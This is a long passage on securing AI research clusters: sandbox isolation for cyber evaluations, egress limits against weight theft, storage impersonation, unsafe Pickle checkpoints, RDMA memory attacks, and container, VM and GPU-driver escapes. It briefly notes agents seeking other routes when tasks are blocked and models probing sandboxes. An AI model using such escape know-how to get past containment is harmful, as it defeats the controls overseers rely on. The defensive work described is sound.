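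Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks its testing partners to verify that the sandbox is isolated before every cyber evaluation. Partners should also have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. By default, the sandbox's only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. These checks take staff time and delay the start of an evaluation, but checking internet access would probably have caught the mistake behind the three incidents.

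### Defences and what they cost researchers

The defences below are roughly in order of how completely they close the routes through shared services.

The strongest option is to replace live fetching with *prefetched* packages, which staff download and approve before any job requests them. A pull-through cache doesn't do this, because it stores whatever jobs request, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Approval takes time, and a package with 150 dependencies needs 150 more decisions unless software makes most of them. A researcher who finds a new package in the afternoon may have to wait until the next day to use it. Agents can also fail tasks because a package is missing, which would make an evaluation understate their ability. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the intended way is impossible, so staff should check that the approved packages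 cover what the tasks need.

As a compromise, OpenAI limits its high-risk jobs to stored internet content that specific work requires, while other research jobs can get permission for live fetching case by case. This spares most researchers the full burden of the stricter rule, provided that someone classifies the jobs correctly.

Once the packages are in place, the site can remove the service's outbound internet access. A separate import machine, which no job can contact, downloads new packages and passes them to the service after the checks. An attacker who fully controls the service then can't connect directly from it to the internet, but may still reach other internal systems. Researchers have to wait for the next import to get new packages, and urgent security fixes are also delayed unless staff have a faster procedure.

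There is some evidence that blocking outbound traffic by default would have helped in real breaches. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports its author's estimate, from an analysis of 70 breaches, that three controls together could have prevented or materially impeded more than 65 per cent of them: blocking outbound traffic by default, hardware-backed authentication, and control over which programs may run. The estimate depends on one person's judgement of what would have happened, and it doesn't give a separate figure for blocking outbound traffic.

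Anthropic has set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and has retired some shared internal services. It has also considered cutting important systems off from outside networks completely, which is called an *air gap*. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run finished models into such environments soon. It published no figures for the loss of productivity, which is likely to be greater for research because research software changes much more often.

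The next defence is to give jobs read-only access, so that a compromised job can't attack others by uploading or overwriting packages and images. Researchers then need another way to share their own software, such as a build service that publishes an image after a colleague approves the code. That slows down people who rebuild an image ten times a day. The site also has to turn off live fetching, because a job with read-only access to a pull-through cache can still change the cache's contents by requesting something new. Read-only access also doesn't keep files confidential, since it was all IBM's testers needed to copy models from SageMaker.

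A site can also run a separate instance of each service for each level of risk. Sandboxes for cyber evaluations might have one mirror, ordinary research a second and the main pretraining run a third. An altered package in the first mirror then does not spread to the other two. The instances also need separate storage and administrator passwords, because an attacker could use shared ones to get from one instance to another. Researchers who move work between levels have to request a transfer and may find different package versions at the new level. Staff also have to update three mirrors instead of one.

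Digests and signatures protect jobs from altered files. A *cryptographic digest* is a short value that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one byte gives a different digest, and with a good modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. An image name such as "training:latest" can point to different images at different times. If the job description gives the digest instead, the node computes the digest of the downloaded image and refuses to start the job if the two differ. For Python packages, a file can list the exact version and digest of every dependency.

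Because a digest doesn't show who chose the file, a reviewer or trusted build system signs the digest, and the node checks the signature. The list of accepted signers must be stored where jobs can't change it. Checking the digest and signature doesn't show that the software is safe, because a reviewer can unknowingly approve a malicious package, and it doesn't stop a service from passing data outside. Every rebuild produces a new digest, so researchers have to update their job descriptions and get a new signature. Software can automate most of this, and a site could exempt quick experiments that have no access to valuable data.

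As part of its repairs, OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a service or job that an attacker has taken over from changing its own network limits. High-risk jobs have two independent sets of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Researchers will probably notice this mainly when they need a new connection, which will require changes in both places.

### Limiting how much data can leave

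A site cannot block all outbound traffic, so it may also limit the volume. This mainly helps protect model weights, because they are so large. In 2025, Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems that held its weights. Security systems could block traffic if unusual volumes suggested a theft. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of the company's network would have great difficulty copying the weights before anyone noticed.

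Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. Copying them out of the cluster would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives staff much longer to notice. A bandwidth limit has to apply to the cluster's total traffic, because 100 nodes each sending 10 megabits per second could together send the weights in about four and a half hours. Storing the weights at a quarter of the numerical precision would also cut the time to a quarter.

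The limit does little to protect a password, a short description of an unpublished method or a small source code file, because each would pass in moments. It also would not stop an agent from attacking an outside system, since the commands take up little space. A copy between two accounts at the same cloud provider might avoid the measured connection. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists a separate control, for a similar problem, that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's protected area.

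When researchers move a checkpoint to another data centre or send a large dataset to a partner, a volume limit can force them to wait or ask for an exception, which staff must remember to remove afterwards. Anthropic found that introducing the limits also improved its ability to detect and respond to problems, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

Anthropic still relied on these limits in 2026. Its February report says they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, but that the company's protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next report again lists the limits among ten controls, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. None of these accounts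 gives the rate limit or reports a test of whether staff would notice a theft in time.

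## Shared storage and the network between the nodes

An intruder inside the cluster can get another tenant's weights without using the outbound connection. The 64 nodes in the researcher's run save checkpoints to storage that other tenants' nodes also use, and they exchange gradients over a network that other jobs share.

### Why the file server believes the node

Suppose the researcher's user number is 5012. When her program opens a file on a network file system such as NFS, the kernel of the compute node sends the server a request with that number and the numbers of her groups. The server compares these with the file's owner and permissions. In the usual configuration, it has no other evidence of the user's identity. Lustre, a file system that spreads data over many servers so that large jobs can read it quickly, also commonly relies on the node to identify the user.

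An ordinary user can't change the number her program runs under, but root can. An attacker with root on one node can therefore run a program as user 6020, and the server will give it the colleague's files, even if the colleague has never used that node.

On Kubernetes, the attacker may not need root on the node. A pod's description can set the user number its programs run under, and the "restricted" security level forbids only zero, root's number. If the pod can also mount the shared file system, whoever starts it may be able to choose 6020. An administrator can prevent this with an admission rule that fixes the permitted user and group numbers for each namespace.

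Li and colleagues note that supercomputing sites set up their storage more for performance and collaboration than for strict separation of tenants. Tightening the separation later therefore tends to disrupt how people already work.

### Limiting what one node can open

Most file servers can treat requests from root as if they came from an account with no privileges, which NFS calls root squashing. This protects root's files, but root on the node can switch to user ID 6020 before making the request, so root squashing does little to separate users from one another. It also interferes with legitimate scripts, such as a prolog that creates a directory for the user on shared storage.

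Mapping each tenant to its own range of user numbers is much stronger. Lustre can group nodes by network address, translate the user numbers each group sends, and show each group only one directory. For example, the server could turn numbers 0 to 9,999 from tenant A's nodes into 100,000 to 109,999, and the same numbers from tenant B's nodes into 200,000 to 209,999. Root on one of A's nodes could still impersonate any user in A, but no number it sent would give access to B's files. With NFS, a site can get a similar result by giving each tenant a separate file system that only that tenant's nodes may mount.

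The mapping works only if each node belongs to one tenant at a time and can't take over another node's network address. If the scheduler lends idle nodes to other tenants, something has to change the mapping before the next job starts.

With Kerberos, the server accepts requests in the researcher's name only with proof derived from her ticket, instead of trusting the user ID that the node reports. An attacker with root can use any tickets on the node but can't act as a colleague who has none there. Kerberos can also encrypt the file traffic, though this slows transfers somewhat.

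Tickets suit long jobs poorly. A ticket typically lasts about ten hours, and many sites let users renew it for about a week. The researcher's job may wait in the queue for longer than that ten hours, start while she is asleep, and need a copy of the ticket on all 64 nodes. A three-week run would need at least 51 ten-hour tickets, and she would have to log in again whenever the renewal period ended. If she forgot, the job could no longer save its checkpoints. A site can store a permanent Kerberos key for the job instead, but anyone who stole it could use it for as long as it stayed valid.

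Object storage avoids user numbers because each job presents its own short-lived token. An attacker with root on the node can steal the token, but it gives no access to other jobs' data. Permissions can also be narrower than file permissions usually are. For example, a job could be allowed to create new checkpoints but not to overwrite or delete old ones, which a separate clean-up program would remove. However, programs that expect ordinary files may need changes, and object stores are a bad fit for work that edits many small files. It seems sensible to keep checkpoints and final weights in object storage, and home directories on a file system with tenant mapping.

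### Checkpoints and datasets that can run code

Permission to change a checkpoint can be more dangerous than permission to read it. Many Python programs save checkpoints with Pickle, the format used in one of the IBM tests on SageMaker. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and these can include calls to functions that run commands. If a node fails and the run resumes from an altered checkpoint, the attacker's code could start on all 64 nodes with the job's identity.

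Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, has no place for such instructions. Each file starts with a list of the arrays' names, types, sizes and positions, followed by the numbers in those arrays. To resume a run, the team also needs some settings and the state of the optimiser (the part of the program that calculates how to adjust the weights). It can save the optimiser's state as further arrays and the settings in a plain text file.

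Older checkpoints may exist only as Pickle files. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a restricted loader for them that accepts only arrays and a short list of simple types. This loader became the default in version 2.6, which also fixed a flaw that let a malicious file bypass the restriction. Some teams instead scan Pickle files for suspicious calls, but a scanner can miss calls its developers didn't anticipate.

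Loading a dataset can also run code. Some datasets come with a Python loading script, some array files contain Pickle objects, and a bug in an image or archive reader may let a malformed file run code. A team can convert each new dataset to a plain format once, in a sandbox without credentials or network access, and give training jobs read-only access to the result. A downloaded model may also come with Python code for an unusual architecture. That code runs even if the weights are in a safe format, so someone has to review it and pin its version.

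None of this detects changes to the values stored in a checkpoint. To detect them, the job can send a digest of each finished checkpoint to a separate service, then recompute the digest and compare the two before resuming. At one gigabyte per second per node, a single node would take about 33 minutes to check a two-terabyte checkpoint, while 64 nodes that each checked an equal part would take about 31 seconds. The digest doesn't help if an attacker controls the training job, because the attacker could then submit a digest of the altered file.

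### Reading another machine's memory

The nodes usually exchange gradients by *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. A program asks the operating system to register a region of memory with the card. The card issues a key for the region, and the program sends the key and the memory address to its partner. From then on, the partner can include both in its requests, and the card where the region is registered checks the key and makes the transfer.

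The operating system is involved only in the set-up, so the transfers bypass its firewall. The memory key works much like a bearer token. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), a leaked key or an overly broad memory region can let one tenant read or corrupt another's data. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) warned that the keys are not really secret, and that storage systems make them easier to guess by registering a few very large regions.

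*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined these protections on InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers, and on RoCE, which carries RDMA over Ethernet. It covered both the protocol designs and the network cards that implement them. In a talk, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight proposed mitigations. The attacks included unauthorised memory access, forged packets and denial of service.

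Several of the weaknesses came from predictable values, including memory keys, connection numbers and the starting numbers of packet sequences. Cards and drivers can fix these by choosing the values at random. Another weakness was that applications put all their connections in one *protection domain*, the group within which connections may use each other's memory regions. A separate domain for each client prevents a key for one client's region from working on another client's connection.

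The lack of encryption and authentication is harder to fix. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues) proposes adding both on the network card. *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues) instead puts the defences in programmable switches, which forward only packets that belong to a registered connection. *Bedrock* also points out that RDMA leaves no audit trail, which makes it difficult to establish afterwards what an intruder read.

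These weaknesses can also expose shared storage. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that an ordinary user could inject packets into any RDMA connection on the local network card and so gain access to solid-state drives elsewhere on the network. The attacks worked against the two most popular implementations of the storage protocol. Correct file permissions would not have stopped them, because the attacks bypassed the operating system.

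These findings are four to five years old, and manufacturers may have changed how their cards generate keys. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still calls RoCE's built-in protections insufficient, but it bases this on the earlier studies, not new tests.

### Dividing the training network

A machine can't use a memory key, even a predictable one, if its packets can't reach the memory that the key opens. Operators therefore divide the network so that each tenant's nodes can communicate only with one another.

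| Network | Label that separates tenants | Who assigns the label | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | Partition key | The subnet manager, a program that configures the network | Network cards, and switches if the operator turns the check on |
| Ethernet | Number of a virtual network | The network administrator or cloud platform | Switches, or a network card that the tenant can't configure |
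| Slingshot | Virtual network identifier | Slurm or another privileged service | The driver on each node, and switches if the operator turns the check on |

Tenants must not be able to choose the label that places their traffic in a partition or virtual network. InfiniBand's partition key is sent unencrypted in every packet, so anyone who sees the traffic can learn it, and the switches should check which nodes may use it. An Ethernet switch should accept from each node only the virtual networks that the administrator assigned to it. An attacker who controlled the subnet manager could change every partition, so it should run in the management zone.

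In Slingshot, HPE's supercomputer network, the driver on each node decides who may use each virtual network, normally by user or group number. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails with containers. A user who is root inside a container can take any user number there and pass as a member of any virtual network allowed on the node. Translating the numbers back to the node's own doesn't solve the problem on Kubernetes, because Kubernetes runs all the containers under one account.

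Friese and colleagues changed the driver to check the container's network namespace, the part of Linux that gives a container its own network connections. The node's kernel assigns each namespace a number that programs inside the container can't change. When a user requests isolation in the job description, a central service reserves an unused virtual network for the job. As Kubernetes creates each container, a plugin configures the driver to let the container's namespace use that network. If no virtual network is available, the container doesn't start. After the job ends, the service waits more than 30 seconds before reusing the network, so that a container that is slow to stop can't share it with a new tenant.

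In tests on two nodes, throughput and latency stayed within 1 per cent of their values without the isolation, a difference the researchers attribute to normal variation. The median delay before a job started rose by 3.5 per cent when jobs arrived gradually and by 1.6 per cent when 500 arrived at once. These tests did not measure resistance to attack. The preliminary penetration test on Isambard-AI later gave some evidence that the isolation works, but it included only one simple attempt to get past it.

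The design also needs a modified driver and libraries, which staff must maintain. The driver checks permission only when a program opens a connection. If staff suspect a job, they should probably end it, because withdrawing its permission may not close the connections it already has.

Watson and colleagues found further limits when they tried the design on Isambard-AI. Each network card had only three hardware pools available to users, and each isolated pod took one. Finished workflows kept their virtual networks reserved until somebody deleted them, so the supply gradually ran out and the team had to set an automatic expiry. The team used encrypted volumes on the nodes' own disks for the trial and left shared storage for several tenants to future work.

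### Neighbours on the same network card

Separate virtual networks on one network card still share the small memory where the card keeps the state of its connections. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) gave containers their own virtual cards on a shared NVIDIA BlueField-3. When one container flooded the card with connections and requests, another's bandwidth fell from 26.6 to 1.6 gigabits per second. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a victim's bandwidth fall from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second on a ConnectX-6 card after a neighbour opened 100 connections. The link wasn't full, as it was carrying only about 38 of its 100 gigabits per second. The neighbour's connections had pushed the victim's connection state out of the card's memory, so the card had to reload it for each packet.

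The neighbour can't read anything this way, but one overloaded card could hold back all 64 nodes of a pretraining run.

Kim and colleagues propose that the card should slow down abusive containers, but they haven't fully built this. Wang and colleagues built a library that counts each tenant's connections and memory regions and refuses requests above a quota. In their tests, it cut the victim's bandwidth loss from 94.5 to 0.08 per cent and added about 36 microseconds to the time needed to open a connection. A hostile tenant can bypass the library because it runs inside the tenant's own program, but a coarser limit in the kernel then restricts the damage. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the library as a way to contain overuse, not as a security boundary. Allocating whole nodes largely avoids the problem, because tenants then don't share a card.

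### NCCL and the cost of encryption

NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, doesn't encrypt training traffic or verify which user is at the other end, leaving both to the network. Between nodes it uses ordinary network connections or RDMA, according to *NCCLZ* (2026). *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) explains that RDMA also bypasses any encryption the operating system could provide, so the data cross the network in readable form. In many large runs, the nodes send each other parts of the weights as well as gradients. Someone who could listen for long enough might therefore collect the whole model, and someone who could alter the traffic might corrupt it.

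Inavolu and Hasan propose encrypting the traffic with MACsec, a standard for protecting network links, on a network card that has its own processors. Training programs wouldn't need to change, and Kubernetes could place sensitive jobs on nodes with suitable cards. Their presentation gives no speed measurements. MACsec usually protects one link at a time, so a compromised switch between two links could still read the data.

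Encryption in the switch needs no special cards, but it is currently far too slow. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 1.9 gigabits per second, compared with 37.2 for unencrypted RDMA on the same equipment. The prototype also used a weak form of encryption that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, and it did not protect against altered or replayed packets.

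GPUs inside one machine communicate over a separate connection, NVLink. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 GPUs don't encrypt this traffic, for performance reasons. The newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested four B200 GPUs and found that encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11 to 18 per cent and made small writes take about four times as long. Bandwidth for all-reduce, the NCCL operation that combines gradients, fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is about 16 per cent, although the paper gives the loss as 10 per cent. NVLink encryption doesn't protect traffic to other nodes.

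For a cluster in one locked building, enforcing the network partitions is probably a better use of staff time than encrypting everything. Encryption is more valuable on links that run between buildings or through another company's equipment, because the operator can't control access to the cables and switches there.

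## Separating a job from its machine: containers, virtual machines and GPUs

Network partitions separate tenants' nodes, but most jobs on a research cluster are too small to fill a node, so several tenants' programs may run on the same machine. A program that gains root there can use the other jobs' credentials and present any user ID to the file server. On a Slurm cluster, it can also read the shared authentication key. How hard it is for a job to gain root depends largely on what separates it from the node's kernel.

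### What a container separates and what it shares

A program makes a *system call* when it needs the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. The kernel shows a program in a container a separate set of files, processes and network connections, and limits the memory and processor time it can use. But the container has no kernel of its own. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. In the one based on ordinary containers, programs saw the same kernel version as the *host*, the machine underneath.

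An ordinary program that can exploit a kernel flaw can often do so from inside a container. Researchers published several such flaws in 2026. Copy Fail gave ordinary users root on nearly every Linux system released since 2017, according to Srnka's *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*. AWS's notice *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) describes related flaws that could also raise a user's privileges. Updating the kernel usually requires restarting the node, which interrupts its jobs.

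Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026. The count overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign catalogue numbers very freely and a job in a container can't reach many of the flaws. But a flaw can remain dangerous for years. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned in June that attackers were escaping from containers on systems that still lacked a patch from 2022.

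The software that sets up a container can also be faulty. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three flaws in runC, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers. The flaws could expose the host, though Velasco knew of no attacks at the time of writing. Sites can block system calls that a job doesn't need and refuse privileged pods. These measures prevent attackers from exploiting many flaws, but containers still share the host's kernel.

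### Adding a layer between the job and the kernel

Google's gVisor intercepts a program's system calls and handles most of them in its own program, called Sentry. Linux has more than 300 system calls, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor's filter allowed Sentry only 84 of them. An attacker would normally have to take over Sentry and then find a host flaw reachable through those 84 calls. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) points out that gVisor doesn't implement every system call, so some programs won't run on it.

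A virtual machine has its own *guest* kernel, so an attacker with full root inside it controls the guest but not the host. A *microVM* is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, so it starts faster and contains less code to attack. One example is Firecracker, which Amazon built for short-lived cloud programs. Its filter allowed only 55 system calls in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines, and Kubernetes can still manage the containers much as usual.

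| Arrangement | What the job shares with its neighbours | What an attacker has to defeat | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | The host's kernel | The kernel or the container software | 0.57 seconds |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind a filter | Sentry, then the kernel | 0.68 seconds |
| Kata Containers | The host's virtualisation software and hardware | The virtual machine's boundary | 1.9 seconds |
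| Firecracker | The host's virtualisation software and hardware | The virtual machine's boundary, then limits on the Firecracker process | 2.4 seconds |
| Whole machine | The network, storage and management systems | Those shared systems | Usually minutes, if the machine has to boot |

The times in seconds come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product called Edera. They cover the whole start-up, including the container inside the virtual machine, so they are longer than the boot times Firecracker's developers report.

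How much isolation slows a running job depends on what the job does. *Goldilocks Isolation* found that Firecracker and gVisor were noticeably slower at copying memory. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) compared several systems as web servers, and Kata was the slowest at almost all file sizes. But a microVM can protect a job from busy neighbours. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program beside up to seven others that used memory heavily. The program slowed down in an ordinary container, while in a Firecracker microVM it started more slowly but then kept its speed. These tests used different machines and tasks, so a site should measure its own jobs before choosing.

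### How well microVMs hold

Products of the same type can differ a great deal. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether sandboxed code could reach 14 kernel features that have figured in past attacks. The code reached five under gVisor, seven in the Firecracker product, 11 in the ordinary container, and 11 and 12 in the other two microVM products. This doesn't make those two products as weak as a container, since reaching a feature isn't the same as exploiting it, and a microVM has its own kernel. But the differences mean that a site should check how a product is configured. It should also check which version it gets, because the default Firecracker version in one self-hosted product had not changed for 399 days.

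Researchers also found ways out of virtual machines in 2026. In August, the hosting company Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million to anyone who could escape its sandboxes. During this challenge, Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in how the host's kernel handles network traffic from virtual machines. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Yibelo used it to get root on a host from inside a Firecracker microVM.

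He had run Firecracker as root and without its *jailer*, which production systems are supposed to use to restrict what an attacker can do after taking over Firecracker. According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, Vercel confirmed that the flaw also leaked host memory on its production machines, but the full takeover happened only in the researchers' laboratory. Amazon said the flaw did not affect its Lambda, Fargate and EC2 services. Other operators have to patch the host's kernel and reboot, because no change inside the virtual machine will help.

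SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes another flaw, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), which could let a virtual machine take over its host. The risk was greatest where virtual machines could run other virtual machines inside them, a feature most sites can turn off. A third flaw, in Kata Containers, let a root user inside a container run code as root on the host. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера* reports that this flaw affected only one of Kata's runtimes and was fixed in version 3.31.0.

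MicroVMs still seem clearly better than containers for untrusted code. Srnka, whose company E2B sells microVM sandboxes, says Copy Fail did not affect the sandboxes because each has its own kernel, and their design supports that claim. But operators have to patch quickly. Yibelo's team told reporters that finding PwnEscape took three days and less than $700 of AI model use, with people directing the search, so others may find similar flaws cheaply.

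### Why GPUs are an exception

A program uses a GPU by sending requests to NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the kernel with full privileges. A container that uses the GPU needs access to that driver, so a driver flaw may give a job control of the host. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in one 2026 release. The worst scored 8.8 out of 10 and could let an attacker run code or gain privileges. The article gives 590.48.01 as the fixed version for Linux. Administrators can't replace a driver while a job is using it, so on a busy cluster they have to either stop the job or wait for it to end.

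The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the driver's libraries and the GPU's device files to each container as it starts. It runs with high privileges on the host while handling an image that a user may have built. The GPU Operator, which installs GPU software on Kubernetes, includes the toolkit. NVIDIA has fixed several serious flaws in the toolkit since 2024, and the table below shows one from each year.

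INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) describe the 2024 flaw. The security company Wiz found the 2025 flaw and describes it in *NVIDIAScape*. BeyondMachines lists the affected versions and reports a second flaw, announced at the same time, that could also let a container escape. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* cover the 2026 flaw.

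| Flaw | Severity | What it allowed | Toolkit versions affected | GPU Operator versions affected | Fixed toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 8.3 | A malicious image could reach the host's files | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 24.6.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | A malicious container could gain root on the host | Up to 1.17.7 | Up to 25.3.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | An attacker could run code, gain privileges and alter data | Up to 1.19.0 | Up to 26.3.1 | 1.19.1 |

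The 2024 and 2026 flaws are both timing errors, in which something can change after the software checks it but before the software uses it. INCIBE notes that the 2024 flaw did not affect sites using the Container Device Interface, a newer way to give containers access to devices. For the 2026 flaw, Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its standards, so sites need the update. Repeated flaws in the toolkit are a good reason to let only approved images run on GPU nodes that several tenants share.

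gVisor helps less with a GPU job than with other jobs, because it passes many of the program's GPU requests to the host's driver. A virtual machine can give better protection if the site assigns it a whole GPU. The driver then runs in the guest's kernel, so a flaw in it exposes only the guest, and the processor's memory controls stop the GPU from reading other parts of the host's memory. Firecracker can't be used for this, since it leaves out GPU support to save memory and start-up time, as *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains. Kata can do it with different virtual machine software underneath.

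### What stays on a GPU, and what partitioning separates

When the researcher's job ends, its weights may still be in the GPU's memory, and a later job could read them unless that memory is cleared first. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reviews studies in which researchers recovered other programs' data, including images, this way. Many of those flaws now have patches.

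*LeftoverLocals* (2024) described a similar leak in local memory, a small, fast store that GPU programs use during calculations. A program could read the responses of someone else's language model running on the same GPU. NVIDIA's current GPUs were not affected, though earlier studies had found leaks on NVIDIA hardware.

Current NVIDIA drivers normally clear the main GPU memory before another program gets it. As a second safeguard, the scheduler's clean-up script can stop leftover processes and reset each GPU before the next tenant's job. This usually takes seconds. The script should also clear the node's temporary files and shared memory, where data-loading programs often leave training examples.

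Cleaning also affects performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that earlier programs could leave a GPU running slowly while it reported full use. One test measured a 16 per cent loss when the true loss was 2 per cent, and a restart fixed the problem.

Sometimes two tenants need the same GPU at once. The driver can make their programs take turns, but one program can then fill the memory or slow the other. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead divides the hardware into up to seven parts, each with its own processing units, memory and share of the cache. A program in one part can't address another part's memory, and an error in one part usually doesn't stop programs in the others.

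Containers on different MIG parts of a GPU still use the same driver and toolkit on the host, so any of the flaws in the table could have let a job escape to the host and reach its neighbours. A site can give each part to a separate virtual machine, but this requires a manager program on the host, and TechRadar reports that two of the 14 flaws were in that program. MIG is a sensible way for colleagues to share an expensive GPU, but tenants who don't trust each other are safer if each has a whole GPU in a separate virtual machine.

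### Confidential computing: protection from the machine's owner

A tenant may also want protection from the provider. Normally, the host can read everything in a virtual machine, including the model's weights. Confidential computing encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the host never has, and it encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The hardware also signs a record of the software that started. The tenant can check this record before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

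An encrypted virtual machine is meant to protect the job inside it from the provider's staff, an attacker who controls the host, other tenants, and someone with physical access to the machine. It doesn't protect the weights from a malicious package in the job, because the package runs inside the same virtual machine. It also doesn't protect the host from the tenant or prevent the provider from switching the machine off.

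The Blackwell study measured the slowdown on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Running a well-configured language model was 1 to 3 per cent slower, and training on all eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower. Poor configurations lost 30 to 40 per cent of their performance. Much of that loss came from the time needed to send each piece of work to the GPU, which rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

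In a test program that sent 181 pieces of work for each step, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded the whole step and sent it as one unit, the step took 1.04 times as long.

Asad and Grunseid, who ran the study, work at the company Confidential.ai. They measured speed and did not test whether the protection holds. They also did not measure training across several servers, so the slowdown on the researcher's 64 nodes could be larger.

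The slowdown was much larger in an earlier test on one H100 GPU that repeatedly loaded different models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without confidential mode, so the mode reduced throughput by about 31 to 41 per cent. Most of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting the models while loading them. A pretraining run loads its model rarely, so this result matters more to a service that switches between many models.

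### Returning a rented machine

A tenant who rents a whole machine doesn't share it with anyone else, but previous tenants may have left something behind on it. They may have had root access for months, and the next tenant has to rely on the provider to clean the machine.

Deleting files usually leaves their contents on the disk, and overwriting a solid-state drive can miss spare areas that only the drive can reach. Many data-centre drives encrypt everything they store and have a command that destroys the key, which makes the data unreadable within seconds. A tenant can also encrypt the disks with a key kept elsewhere, which protects the data even if the provider forgets to wipe them. Memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a quick restart may not clear it, so the provider should turn the machine off completely.

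*Firmware is* the software stored in hardware such as the mainboard, GPUs, network cards and drives. It survives a disk wipe, so a tenant who can alter it could leave code that runs again beneath the next tenant's operating system. The provider should buy hardware that accepts only firmware signed by its maker, compare the installed versions with an approved list after each rental, and reinstall any that differ.

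The *baseboard management controller* (BMC) is a small computer on the mainboard with its own processor, software and network connection, and it works even when the main machine is off. Administrators use it to restart the machine or install an operating system remotely, so whoever controls it can control every later tenant's system. A tenant with root may be able to send commands to the BMC from inside the machine. The provider should block those commands where possible, keep the BMC on a network that tenants can't reach, and reset its accounts, settings and software after each rental.

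All this takes the machine out of use. Hypothetically, if cleaning takes two hours and the average rental lasts three days, the provider loses about 2.7 per cent of the machine's time. With two-hour rentals it would lose half, so virtual machines suit short rentals better.

Tenants can also create openings for attackers while renting a machine. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing NVIDIA's GPU monitoring program to the internet without a password. A flaw in the program could let outsiders crash it and perhaps slow the jobs on the machine. The GPU cloud company Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had set up all the exposed copies on its machines. Another monitoring program revealed firmware versions on 12,096 hosts, which could help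 attackers find machines with old firmware.

### Choosing for three jobs

For the researcher's pretraining run, containers on whole nodes are probably enough. She uses every GPU, no other tenant shares the machines, and colleagues have reviewed most of the code. A virtual machine would add another layer for staff to maintain around the fast network and GPUs. But a bad dependency could escape from the container and gain root, so the storage mapping and network partitions have to limit what a node can reach. If she rents the machines from a provider she doesn't fully trust, confidential computing might add two to three days to a three-week run, perhaps more because nobody measured the slowdown across 64 nodes. The delay would be worth it for very valuable weights, provided a trial run on several nodes works.

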